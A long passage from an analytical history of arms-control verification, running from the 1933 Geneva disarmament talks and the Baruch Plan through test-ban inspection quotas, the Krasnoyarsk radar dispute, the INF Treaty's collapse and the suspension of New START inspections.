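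Britain offered little. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1933) opened with a British declaration that any war in breach of the Pact of Paris, the 1928 treaty renouncing war, was a matter of interest to every party, and that the parties would then confer on what to do. These articles did not cover breaches of the arms limits, such as forbidden tanks. In June the French premier, Édouard Daladier, was still insisting that Britain and the United States declare what steps they would take after a violation, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Disarmament Problem* (1933). In the compliance condition's terms, France expected inspectors to raise p, the chance of detection, but worried about q, the chance of a response, which was reasonable after the Allies' experience with Germany in the 1920s.

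The British government had its own reason to dislike inspectors, who would have revealed its military shortages, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) quotes a 1932 Admiralty paper which warned that some stocks of war material had sunk to "a dangerously low level". Britain could accept this only as long as other countries did not know. In 1933 ministers added that inspections would show France how little Britain could do to honour its guarantee under the Locarno treaties.

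These papers were secret, so Britain was not posturing for the public. The Admiralty may still have exaggerated, since it was arguing to a Cabinet that might have cut its ships further. The danger was also unusual, because Britain feared losing a friendly country's trust at least as much as it feared an enemy finding targets.

Germany wanted equality, and its governments demanded that other countries reduce their arms to the level the Treaty of Versailles had set for Germany or allow Germany to rearm. It stayed away from the conference from the summer of 1932 until that December, when five powers, including Britain and France, conceded that it was entitled to equal rights within a system that provided security for all. Nobody had worked out how to give France security and Germany equality at the same time.

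By the autumn of 1933, Britain, France and the United States had settled on a trial period of about four years. Inspectors would start work and Germany would reorganise its army before the heavily armed countries made most of their cuts. Simon presented the scheme in Geneva on 14 October, and Germany announced that day that it was leaving both the conference and the League.

The trial period gave Germany a real grievance, because it postponed equality again. But it would also have sent inspectors into German factories just as Hitler was preparing to triple the army. He saw no gain from a limit near the level on offer, and no method of inspection could have changed that. In April 1934 he offered to accept supervision in exchange for an army of 300,000. France broke off the talks because it saw no gain from a treaty that would legalise German rearmament.

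Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat and writer who ran the disarmament section of the League's secretariat for much of the 1920s, had expected something like this. His first conclusion, in a lecture reviewed in The Spectator's *A Peace Symposium* (1929), was that "the problem of disarmament is not the problem of disarmament." He argued that countries arm because they distrust each other, so a conference that starts with the arms is working on a symptom. In his memoirs he compared disarming before the quarrels were settled to undressing in winter, and said that people would undress without a committee once the weather was warm.

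Madariaga was also scathing about the choice of negotiators. He thought expecting a disarmament treaty from a commission of military officers was like expecting a declaration of atheism from a commission of clergymen. He had doubts about the 1922 naval agreement too. In a passage quoted by The Spectator (1929), he asked whether the Washington conference had been as rich in "true international wealth" as in savings for the five navies.

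His argument describes France and Germany in 1933 well, but the Washington treaty is the best evidence against it. Distrust between Japan and the United States made agreement harder in 1922, yet for more than a decade they kept a limit on battleships that both could check and that both, for a time, found cheaper than an arms race.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States had a handful of atomic bombs, and no other country had any. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority, studied how to prevent an arms race. It concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that makes electricity can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge the intentions behind thousands of legal activities. The committee proposed that an international authority should own or manage the dangerous activities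 itself, starting with uranium mining. A government caught running its own uranium plant would then be in violation, whatever it said the plant was for.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His main addition was a proposal for swift penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto.

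Baruch wanted a clause removing the veto over punishment, to make it likely that violators would be punished. No treaty text can ensure that, and punishing a great power for building atomic bombs would probably have meant war. Acheson thought the clause added nothing and would make a Soviet refusal almost certain. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted in most UN bodies and relied on its veto, so the clause also looked as if it were aimed at one country.

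The order of the steps was a bigger obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the control system would come into effect in stages, and the United States would give up its national control over atomic energy only as far as each stage required. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that international controls start only after a ban on atomic weapons was in effect. According to *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962), his proposal required every government to stop making atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force, and to pass laws to punish violations in the following six months.

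Each plan would have left the other side exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and laboratories and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had broken down halfway, the Americans would have had a monopoly and known where to strike. Even if it had succeeded, only American scientists would have known from experience how to build a bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have scrapped its only advantage in exchange for a promise that nobody could check, from a government that was already working on a bomb.

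In the notation used earlier, both governments might have preferred a finished and reliable ban (C) to a race (R), but each feared getting stuck at S before reaching C. Smaller steps could have reduced that fear but not removed it, because knowledge of how to build a bomb cannot be divided into small parts.

However, it is doubtful that either government even wanted the finished ban. Gallagher (2019) contrasts the Acheson–Lilienthal committee and its supporters with a much larger group of American officials and experts who wanted to benefit from nuclear superiority for as long as possible (*Re-thinking the Unthinkable*). Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb project in August 1945 and gave no sign of being willing to stop it. He probably preferred a race that would end with a Soviet bomb to a ban that left the Americans with the know-how.

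The Soviet Union became more flexible about inspection, but the parties still did not agree on the limit. In 1947 it proposed an International Control Commission with wide powers of inspection. Krass notes in the SIPRI book that the Soviet Union described the proposal as an addition to Gromyko's plan, which implied that the bombs still had to be eliminated first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

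Krass thinks both governments sincerely believed in the order they preferred for disarmament and controls. The Americans thought a promise to disarm was empty without controls, while the Soviet leaders thought inspecting a country that had not disarmed was spying. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin later compared the American approach to quarrelling about mothballs for a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass answers on the Americans' behalf that shooting the bear would be a waste if nobody could preserve the skin.

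### What happened when one side gave way

One way to test whether a government's objection is sincere is to see how it responds when the other side tries to address it. The Western powers faced this test in 1955. For years they had insisted that an effective control organisation be in place before any disarmament began. On 10 May the Soviet Union offered to admit international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, welcomed what he called a reversal of the Soviet line, but said the offer still fell short of the minimum needed.

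The United States then suspended the negotiations, although the Soviet delegates wanted to continue, and later withdrew all the substantive positions it had taken there on levels of disarmament. In July President Eisenhower proposed instead that each country open its skies to the other's reconnaissance aircraft. Krass concludes that this put the relationship between inspection and disarmament "back to square one". The American government evidently objected to the limits as well as to the means of checking them.

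The aerial proposal, known as Open Skies, is harder to interpret. Eisenhower's government feared a surprise attack, and photographs would have reduced that fear. But the American air force also had enough weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked an accurate list of their locations, which the same photographs would have supplied. The Soviet Union refused, as many people think Washington expected. In Krass's view, it had good reasons to refuse beyond a taste for secrecy.

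Finkelstein, writing in 1962, suspected that both governments found it comfortable to disagree about inspection. Bargaining over which weapons to give up could reveal a government's greatest worries, while arguing about inspectors was abstract and revealed little. The British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker, whom Finkelstein cites, found that the real disagreements in 1952 and from 1954 to 1957 were about how far to cut armaments.

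### Control posts and concealed explosions

The test-ban talks began with scientists. In July and August 1958, experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva and agreed on a design for a network to detect nuclear tests. It called for 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with a staff of about 30, along with ten ships, and aircraft to sample the air. The experts expected the network to detect most explosions of at least five kilotons, about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each year, 20 to 100 earthquakes of similar strength would still look suspicious, and inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

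Diplomats began negotiating a treaty that October, while both sides suspended their tests. In January 1959 the American delegation announced that new data from underground explosions in Nevada suggested the experts' estimates were too optimistic. The signals were weaker than expected, which meant that many more earthquakes would be hard to tell apart from tests. Soviet negotiators suspected the United States of going back on an agreement.

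American opponents of a ban then raised the possibility that large underground tests could be muffled. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb exploded in the middle of a huge underground cavity would shake the surrounding rock far less. The signal might be 300 times weaker, so a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton explosion. The physicist Hans Bethe, who favoured a test ban, had to explain this theory to the Soviet scientists in Geneva. He later said he had been embarrassed to imply that they might cheat on such a scale.

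A 1966 test confirmed this effect, known as decoupling. The United States exploded a small bomb in a cavity left by an earlier one in a Mississippi salt dome, and the signal was about 70 times weaker than it would otherwise have been. But hiding a 300-kiloton explosion in salt would take a hole more than 300 metres across, and the violator would have to dig it, dispose of the salt and keep radioactive gas from leaking out, all without anyone noticing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that opponents of the ban could assume everything would go well for the cheat and treat any remaining chance of undetected cheating as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult the work would be and what would happen to a cheat who was caught.

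People still argue about decoupling. In February 2026 an American under-secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of having used it to hide a nuclear test in June 2020. The organisation that runs the global monitoring network replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time, but a claim that a test was too well hidden to detect is very hard to disprove. Batool, in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, argues that Washington can use such an accusation both to press China into talks and to make a return to American testing seem normal.

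### Three inspections or seven

Since seismometers could not identify every tremor, the negotiators argued about how many sites inspectors could visit. According to Krass, the United States first wanted the right to inspect any unidentified event, then a fraction of these events, and then 20 a year. Under President Kennedy it lowered the number to eight and finally seven, with six as an undisclosed fallback. The Soviet Union at first accepted no inspections and later accepted three. It was also the first to propose "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations that each side would install on its own territory and let foreign scientists visit. The United States did not accept them as a substitute for inspections.

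American negotiators insisted that the number of visits was a technical question, and Soviet negotiators insisted that it was political. A simple calculation shows that both were partly right. Suppose that 70 tremors remain unexplained in a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three visits then have a 37 percent chance of exposing at least one test, and seven visits have a 68 percent chance. With the payoffs used earlier, and if exposure is certain to bring a response, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches 50 percent, so seven visits would deter it and three would not.

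But that threshold depends on how much the secret tests are worth. If successful cheating is worth 8 instead of 10, the threshold falls to 33 percent and three visits are enough. If the cheat needs only one test, seven visits will detect that test only a tenth of the time. Real inspectors would do better because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. A seismologist can supply the 37 and the 68, but it takes military and political judgement to decide how much a few secret tests would help the other side.

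The remaining difference of four visits a year also became a matter of prestige. In April 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to offer three visits because he believed the United States would accept that number. When it asked for more, he felt he had been made to look foolish. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and many senators already thought seven visits were too few. Daley adds that the two sides still disagreed about how the inspections would work and about the wording of the treaty, so a compromise on five visits would not have been enough to complete it.

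In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Corden notes that it relied on national technical means, so it needed no on-site inspections. The superpowers went on to explode more than a thousand nuclear devices underground.

This suited some of those who had judged a full ban unverifiable. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the treaty conditional on several safeguards, including a vigorous programme of underground tests. Better seismometers would not have changed their minds, because they wanted to go on developing weapons.

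### Gallagher on the uses of doubt

Nancy Gallagher's *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) is the most detailed account of how people use such doubts. Gallagher, a political scientist who later worked on the American campaign to ratify a full test ban, found that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the treaty and think that workable verification will not have intolerable drawbacks.

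She gives two reasons for failure. Some of the difficulty comes from how the superpowers verified treaties. Each side watched the other as an adversary, which gave one side opportunities to spy and the other reasons to hide things. Opponents of a treaty then make the difficulty worse. They may demand a standard of proof that the other government cannot accept, or describe a way of cheating that nobody can rule out. In her 2019 article she calls such arguments "unfalsifiable technical claims" that hide political or parochial motives.

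This is persuasive for the United States, where a minority of senators can block a treaty and its opponents have good reason to use the most respectable argument available. Direct evidence also supports it. Krass reports that President Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, thought Nixon must have known that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept the demand. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration said that a complete test ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security*, argues that opponents of a ban in those years misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then presented them as a fatal flaw.

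This explanation can fit almost any objection, which is its weakness. A senator who asks for seven visits when three would be enough may be trying to wreck the treaty or may honestly think three are too few. Nixon's instructions and the Joint Chiefs' safeguards are better evidence of a pretext.

### Coe and Vaynman on what inspectors see

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals who end an arms race evenly matched didn't save money by agreeing to the same balance at a lower level. Fear of cheating does not fully explain it, because a government can dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections which show whether a state is complying also expose it to attack, a problem they call the transparency–security trade-off. For example, inspectors who check a base for forbidden missiles also learn how to attack the base.

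In their model, one state might arm secretly, and the other might monitor it and can respond by attacking or by arming too. Under an agreement with inspections, the inspectors must see enough to make cheating unattractive (the compliance condition again), but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement.

The second requirement can be written, leaving out some details of timing, as

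G + H ≤ V.

V is the value of peace without arming to the two states together. G is what the monitoring state could get by attacking or racing, using what it learned from monitoring. H is what the inspected state could get by throwing the inspectors out and arming. The two states have only V to share, and an agreement has to give each of them at least as much as it could get by breaking the agreement.

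Suppose V is 10, H is 3, and G would be 5 without inspections. If the access needed to deter cheating raises G to 6, H + G is 9 and both states can gain from an agreement. If it raises G to 8, H + G is 11 and no division of the 10 can satisfy both. Both states are then sincere when the inspected state refuses access and the monitoring state refuses to trust it.

Coe and Vaynman's condition for agreement follows from this. If a state can check its rival well enough from outside, the two can agree without inspections. If it can't, they need a level of access high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe. Where no such level exists, there will be no agreement.

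In the model, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states would always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response. This contradicts Madariaga, because perfect monitoring would make trust unnecessary.

Coe and Vaynman's argument also implies that every government could gain from some limit. They reason that arming wastes money, so some bargain must be better for both sides, and that even people who believe in nuclear superiority should want it at the lowest possible cost. But their model lets the monitoring state compensate its rival for staying unarmed by making concessions in their other disputes. Nobody could have offered Stalin anything worth as much to him as a bomb in 1946, or Hitler an acceptable substitute for an army in 1933. The model also assumes that the injured state stops these concessions as soon as it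 detects cheating, but the Allies did much less than this in the 1920s.

### The evidence for the trade-off

Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Iraq had largely disarmed but kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as proof that it was hiding something. Most of the obstruction happened at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of the service that both concealed weapons and guarded his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. This gave him good reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces even if there were no weapons there, and captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether inspections endangered the regime.

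According to a 1951 CIA estimate cited by Coe and Vaynman, freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also expose more American secrets. In 1959 the Soviet Union told the United Nations that inspectors could gather information damaging to a country's security for as long as disarmament was incomplete. A top-secret paper written for the US arms control agency in 1963, which Coe and Vaynman quote in their online appendix, concluded that the main Soviet worry about inspections was military, because access to Soviet territory "might yield additional target information". It also listed a secondary Soviet objection, that inspectors would be a source of authority on Soviet soil which the Communist Party did not control. This paper is especially useful because the American analysts were writing in private and had no reason to flatter the Soviet position.

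The pattern of agreements mostly fits as well. The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica in 1959, where it had no missile bases to reveal, so it did not object to inspectors as such. Talks on freezing the number of missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded without inspectors after satellites improved. In the INF Treaty, the two sides replaced "anytime, anywhere" visits with narrower ones that protected other secrets.

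The severity of the trade-off is uncertain. Coe and Vaynman infer it mainly from officials' statements, and officials who dislike a treaty have an incentive to call inspections dangerous. Soviet records are also sparse. In the INF case, Soviet leaders decided that their generals had been using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence, so their estimate of the danger changed along with their politics.

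Coe and Vaynman respond to accounts like Gallagher's by arguing that domestic opponents are troublesome only because the trade-off is severe. On their view, even the most suspicious American senator would have had no objections left if the Soviet Union could safely have opened every site. But American governments backed away from limits in 1955 and the early 1980s for reasons other than weak verification, which suggests otherwise.

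### Which explanation fits which refusal

The trade-off explains Britain's reluctance at Geneva quite well, but that reluctance did not cause the conference to fail. By October 1933 Britain had agreed to a trial of supervision, and Germany left anyway. Hitler did fear inspectors, but he feared they would find his violations, not other secrets. A better explanation is that Germany had nothing to gain from the limit, and neither did France once the only limit on offer allowed a larger German army. The French demand for guarantees fits neither Gallagher's account nor Coe and Vaynman's, because France was asking what its partners would do if inspectors found a violation.

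The Baruch Plan also involved this trade-off, because the Soviet Union would have had to show its mines and laboratories to the only country that could attack them with atomic bombs. But the trade-off was probably not decisive. Even if the inspectors had revealed no secrets, the plan would have left Stalin without a bomb while the Americans still knew how to make one. Many Americans also supported the plan expecting the Soviet Union to reject it.

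In the test-ban talks, the two explanations apply to different governments. The trade-off accounts for much of the Soviet behaviour. The Soviet government hid its missile sites, so it had something to lose from foreigners touring the country, especially since, as Finkelstein points out, Soviet military strength depended on secrecy far more than Western strength did. The offer of black boxes also suggests sincerity, because a government that only wanted to block a treaty had no need to propose a less revealing way of checking it. The trade-off cannot easily explain the gap between three visits and seven. Once Khrushchev had agreed to let inspectors in, four more visits a year to the sites of seismic events would have revealed little about his missiles.

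Gallagher's account fits the American side better, though it doesn't fit every American. Kennedy wanted a full ban and kept lowering his demands to get one. The weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing, and uncertainty about hidden explosions gave them an argument that Kennedy could not refute before the Senate. He settled for the part of the ban that needed no inspectors and that the Joint Chiefs could accept.

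The trade-off makes it hard to treat verification and willingness as separate causes. In the notation used earlier, more access raises p but also lowers C, because an inspected treaty is worth less to a state that has to expose its secrets. A government may therefore prefer a limit to a race and still refuse the only inspections that would make the limit reliable. Unlike Hitler's refusal, this one can change with better inspection methods. The black boxes were an early attempt to collect only seismic readings, and Daley sees the same task in data centres, where a monitor would have to confirm how much computing a laboratory had done without learning what it had computed.

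## Treaty commissions when relations between the parties change

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range nuclear forces, which each side could check by photographing the other's missile silos from orbit. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile defence sites, later reduced to one. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Officials called the pair SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them.

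Over the next four decades the two governments (with Russia replacing the Soviet Union in 1991) agreed on several more treaties and set up consultative commissions to discuss suspected violations. The commissions all worked in much the same way, while relations between the governments improved and worsened several times. Krass expected the politics to matter more than the machinery. In *The politics of verification*, a chapter of the SIPRI book, he notes that a solved technical problem stays solved, but détente can become confrontation "almost overnight".

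### The Standing Consultative Commission

The ABM Treaty called for a Standing Consultative Commission, and the two governments set it up in December 1972. Each appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a small staff, and the delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year. Either side could raise a question about compliance or about something ambiguous in its satellite photographs. The commissioners also worked out how each side would dismantle old launchers so that the other could confirm it from space. They took no votes and could not give orders. Neither side could publish the proceedings unless the other agreed.

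In 1973 American satellites photographed silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields. If these were for missiles, the Soviet Union was exceeding its limit. The Soviet side replied that the silos were underground launch-control centres. The Americans kept watching, and by early 1977 they had concluded from their own intelligence that this was true.

The Soviet Union had complaints too. American crews had put large shelters over some missile silos to keep the weather off while they worked, and Soviet officials objected that the shelters hid the silos from their satellites. The United States denied concealing anything but shrank the shelters by nearly half. In 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers it had to give up in exchange for new submarine missiles. It admitted the delay, promised to finish by 1 June and to hold back more submarines until then, and kept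 both promises.

Secrecy probably helped in these cases, but both governments wanted a second SALT treaty, and neither gave up much by explaining a silo or shrinking a shelter. The disputes of the 1970s are therefore weak evidence of how the commission would handle a violation that one side wanted to continue.

### Critics and defenders of the commission

Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator from Wyoming who had advised the SALT negotiators, thought the whole argument about compliance missed the point. In October 1983, President Reagan received Wallop's article "Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?" from his national security adviser. A copy survives in the Reagan Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983).

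Wallop mainly complained that the treaties limited what satellites could count instead of what was dangerous. SALT I froze the number of launchers, but the Soviet Union then replaced most of its single-warhead SS-11 missiles with types that carried several warheads each. This stretched a definition in the agreement without directly breaking it, and created the threat to American missiles that the negotiators had set out to prevent. The disputes over old launchers and unfamiliar silos had almost nothing to do with that threat.

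The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the United States never ratified but said it would observe, was meant to close this gap by allowing each side only one new type of land-based long-range missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from existing ones by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or payload, but the difference was not a violation until after the twelfth flight test. In 1983 Senator James McClure accused the Soviet Union of testing a second new type. Senator Joseph Biden disagreed. There had been only three tests. Wallop thought Biden was technically right and McClure was right in substance, but that both were quibbling while the Soviet Union built several new missiles for each American one.

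Wallop also reworked Iklé's reasons for expecting democracies to let violations pass. In his version, many politicians have staked their reputations on the treaty, and because talks are always under way, it is never "a good time" to accuse the other side. Each ally also hesitates because the others do. Wallop borrowed Iklé's example of Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from saying that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles.

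These reasons explain why the injured side might acquiesce. Wallop, however, thought that treaties of this kind would leave the United States in danger even if the Soviet Union complied fully, so he did not want better enforcement. In terms of the compliance condition, he saw no gain from the limits. Some of his evidence was also weak. He accused American geophysicists of changing their method of estimating Soviet test yields because they disliked the old method's results, but the measurements of 1988 supported the change.

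Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the commission an "Orwellian memory-hole" for American complaints. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner and one of its defenders, replied that it had dealt successfully with the questions of the 1970s and could do so again if political leaders supported it. The commission had worked well in the 1970s but was achieving little by the mid-1980s, so both sides could cite its record.

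### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In July 1983, about when Wallop's article came out, an American satellite photographed an enormous radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a large radar deep inland could help direct a nationwide missile defence. Such radars take years to build, so banning them gave each side plenty of warning that the other might be preparing a defence.

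The new radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory. When the Americans raised it in the commission that autumn, the Soviet side answered that the radar would track objects in space, a use the treaty permitted anywhere. American analysts did not believe this explanation, because the station was poorly placed to track satellites and looked almost the same as one at Pechora that the Soviet Union described as an early-warning radar. In January 1984 Reagan told Congress that the new radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later he called it a violation without qualification.

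The Soviet government accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The United States was replacing its old warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with modern ones, and the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a party's own territory. The US government said it was only modernising existing stations, but some American arms control experts found this unconvincing. In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up both projects. The Reagan administration refused to trade what it considered legal radars for an illegal one.

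Soviet policy then changed in steps. In September 1987 officials let three American congressmen walk around the site. The congressmen found an unfinished building and doubted that it could direct a missile defence. Construction stopped the next month. In 1988 the United States announced that it would sign no new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar came down, and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the station into an international space centre. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it without conditions. On 23 October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station violated the ABM Treaty. Demolition followed in the early 1990s.

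Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth about the station. The leadership may have needed that long to learn what the radar was for, but the radar's location was never in doubt. Soviet officials who later wrote about the decision said the military had known the site was illegal. The radar would close the last gap in the country's warning system, and a legal station further north would have cost much more to build because of the permafrost.

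The violation ended because Soviet policy changed, not because detection improved. The Americans knew the radar's position and direction from the first photographs, and the 1987 visit mainly showed them that it was less threatening than they had feared. A new leader was not enough to end the violation, since Gorbachev had been in power for more than four years when he gave way. The radar was endangering two agreements that he valued more. By 1989 he badly wanted to cut military spending and sign a treaty on long-range missiles, and the Americans had made the radar an obstacle to that treaty. The violation was also weakening the ABM Treaty's supporters in Washington just when the Reagan administration wanted to read the treaty more loosely so that it could test defences in space.

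The case partly supports Wallop. The commission discussed the radar for years without resolving the dispute, and foreign ministers settled it. But his account of democracies did not fit his own government, which made the charge public within months and repeated it for almost six years.

The United States then ended the ABM Treaty itself. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice because he wanted defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. He did not accuse Russia of a violation. Verification was working, but the United States no longer thought it benefited from limiting missile defences.

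### The INF Treaty and a new cruise missile

Wallop ended his article by doubting that any set of words could induce Soviet leaders to undo their military gains. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. Wallop was one of only five senators who voted against the treaty. Reagan had proposed much the same terms for the longer-range missiles in 1981, but the Soviet Union had refused. By 1987 the United States had put its own missiles in Western Europe, some of them within minutes' flight of Soviet territory, and Gorbachev had come to power. Historians disagree about which of these changes mattered more.

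Under the INF Treaty, inspectors counted the declared missiles, watched their destruction and checked that bases had closed. Afterwards, each side could make short-notice visits to listed sites, 20 a year at first, then 15 and finally 10. Each also kept inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. These rights expired on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after the treaty took effect. The treaty had no end date, so from then on each government relied on national technical means and other intelligence.

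Russia developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, in those years. American officials privately raised concerns about its tests with their Russian counterparts in 2013, and the Obama administration publicly charged Russia with a violation in July 2014. According to American intelligence, Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either test alone might have looked legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile of forbidden range. By early 2017 American officials were saying that Russia had deployed it.

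The Americans had known of the missile for more than three years by then, so the verification was sound by Nitze's standard even without inspectors. But they lacked evidence they could use in public. They did not name the missile at first, to protect their sources, so Russian officials could reply that they did not know which one the Americans meant. The United States did not publish the name until November 2017.

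The consultative commission of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had not met since 2003 when it convened at American request in November 2016. It met again in December 2017, and each time the two sides repeated their positions. Russia denied that its 9M729 missile could fly further than 500 kilometres. It also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. In January 2019 Russian officers displayed the missile's canister and launcher near Moscow. The Americans did not attend, saying that a static display could not show how far the missile flew. The following month the United States gave notice that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

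Russia was unhappy with the treaty years before the United States accused it of a violation. In 2007, President Putin complained that the treaty barred Russia from having weapons that several of its neighbours were acquiring. The Trump administration gave the Russian violation as its legal reason for leaving, but Trump also complained that China was free to build such missiles. By 2019 both governments seem to have thought they could do at least as well without the limit, and a better commission would probably not have saved the treaty. A harsher American response while Russia was still testing might have saved it, but the Obama administration chose to keep the treaty and press Russia to return to compliance.

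### How New START worked

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. A separate limit of 800 covered launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

Under New START, the United States and Russia kept a shared database of the locations, numbers and technical features of the weapons the treaty limited. They updated it twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Inspectors visited bases to check the database, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) explains. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the host opened it with the warheads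 covered, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

Even a few such checks give a cheating party some risk of being caught. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than the host declared, ten random checks in a year would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one, and twenty checks over two years would have an 88 percent chance.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. In 2011 both made all 18, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2021 they had carried out 328 between them and exchanged 21,727 notifications, or about six a day, according to official figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. Because inspections stopped in the spring of 2020, the two governments must have used almost every visit allowed until then. A routine visit,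 unlike a challenge inspection, involves no accusation, and each side received as many as it made.

These years also included Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and the dispute over the 9M729. Relations were bad, but inspections continued because both governments still wanted to know what was on the other's missiles. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission also dealt with a dispute over launchers the United States had converted to non-nuclear use. Russia said it could not verify that they would stay converted. FAS's *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* points out that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. Talks on the dispute were still going on in 2019, and inspections continued meanwhile.

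### Why Russia stopped the inspections

In 2020 the two sides agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it permitted. When the United States tried to restart inspections in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, Russia refused. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions made it impossible for Russian inspectors to work in the United States on equal terms. American officials denied this. That November Russia called off a meeting of the consultative commission.

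In January 2023 the United States for the first time accused Russia of violating New START. It accused Russia of refusing inspections and meetings, not of hiding weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the State Department thought Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any excess earlier in the year had not been militarily significant.

Putin announced in February that Russia was suspending the treaty but would keep to its limits. He said Russia would resume its obligations only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks (Arms Control Association, *New START on the Brink*). In March Russia stopped sharing data about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, Associated Press). The United States rejected the suspension as legally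 baseless and responded by withholding its own data, notifications and inspections (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). It also offered talks without preconditions on a successor treaty, but Russia reportedly declined that December.

Putin's conditions suggest that he was using the inspections as leverage over Ukraine, but he also gave a security reason. Ukrainian drones had struck Russian bomber bases in December 2022, and he said that the West had helped guide them and now wanted to inspect the bases. He offered no public proof, but a country at war has good reason to keep its enemy's main supplier of weapons away from its airfields. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. His concern may have been sincere even if the suspension was also a bargaining move.

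Russia does not seem to have refused inspections in order to hide a large build-up. The U.S. State Department (2025) reported that Russia had repeatedly claimed, publicly and privately, that it would keep to the central limits. The department thought Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. Without inspectors or data, the department could not be more exact. Still, both sides apparently stayed at or near the limits for three years without inspections, which suggests that both still preferred the limits to an arms race.

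### The end of New START and what followed

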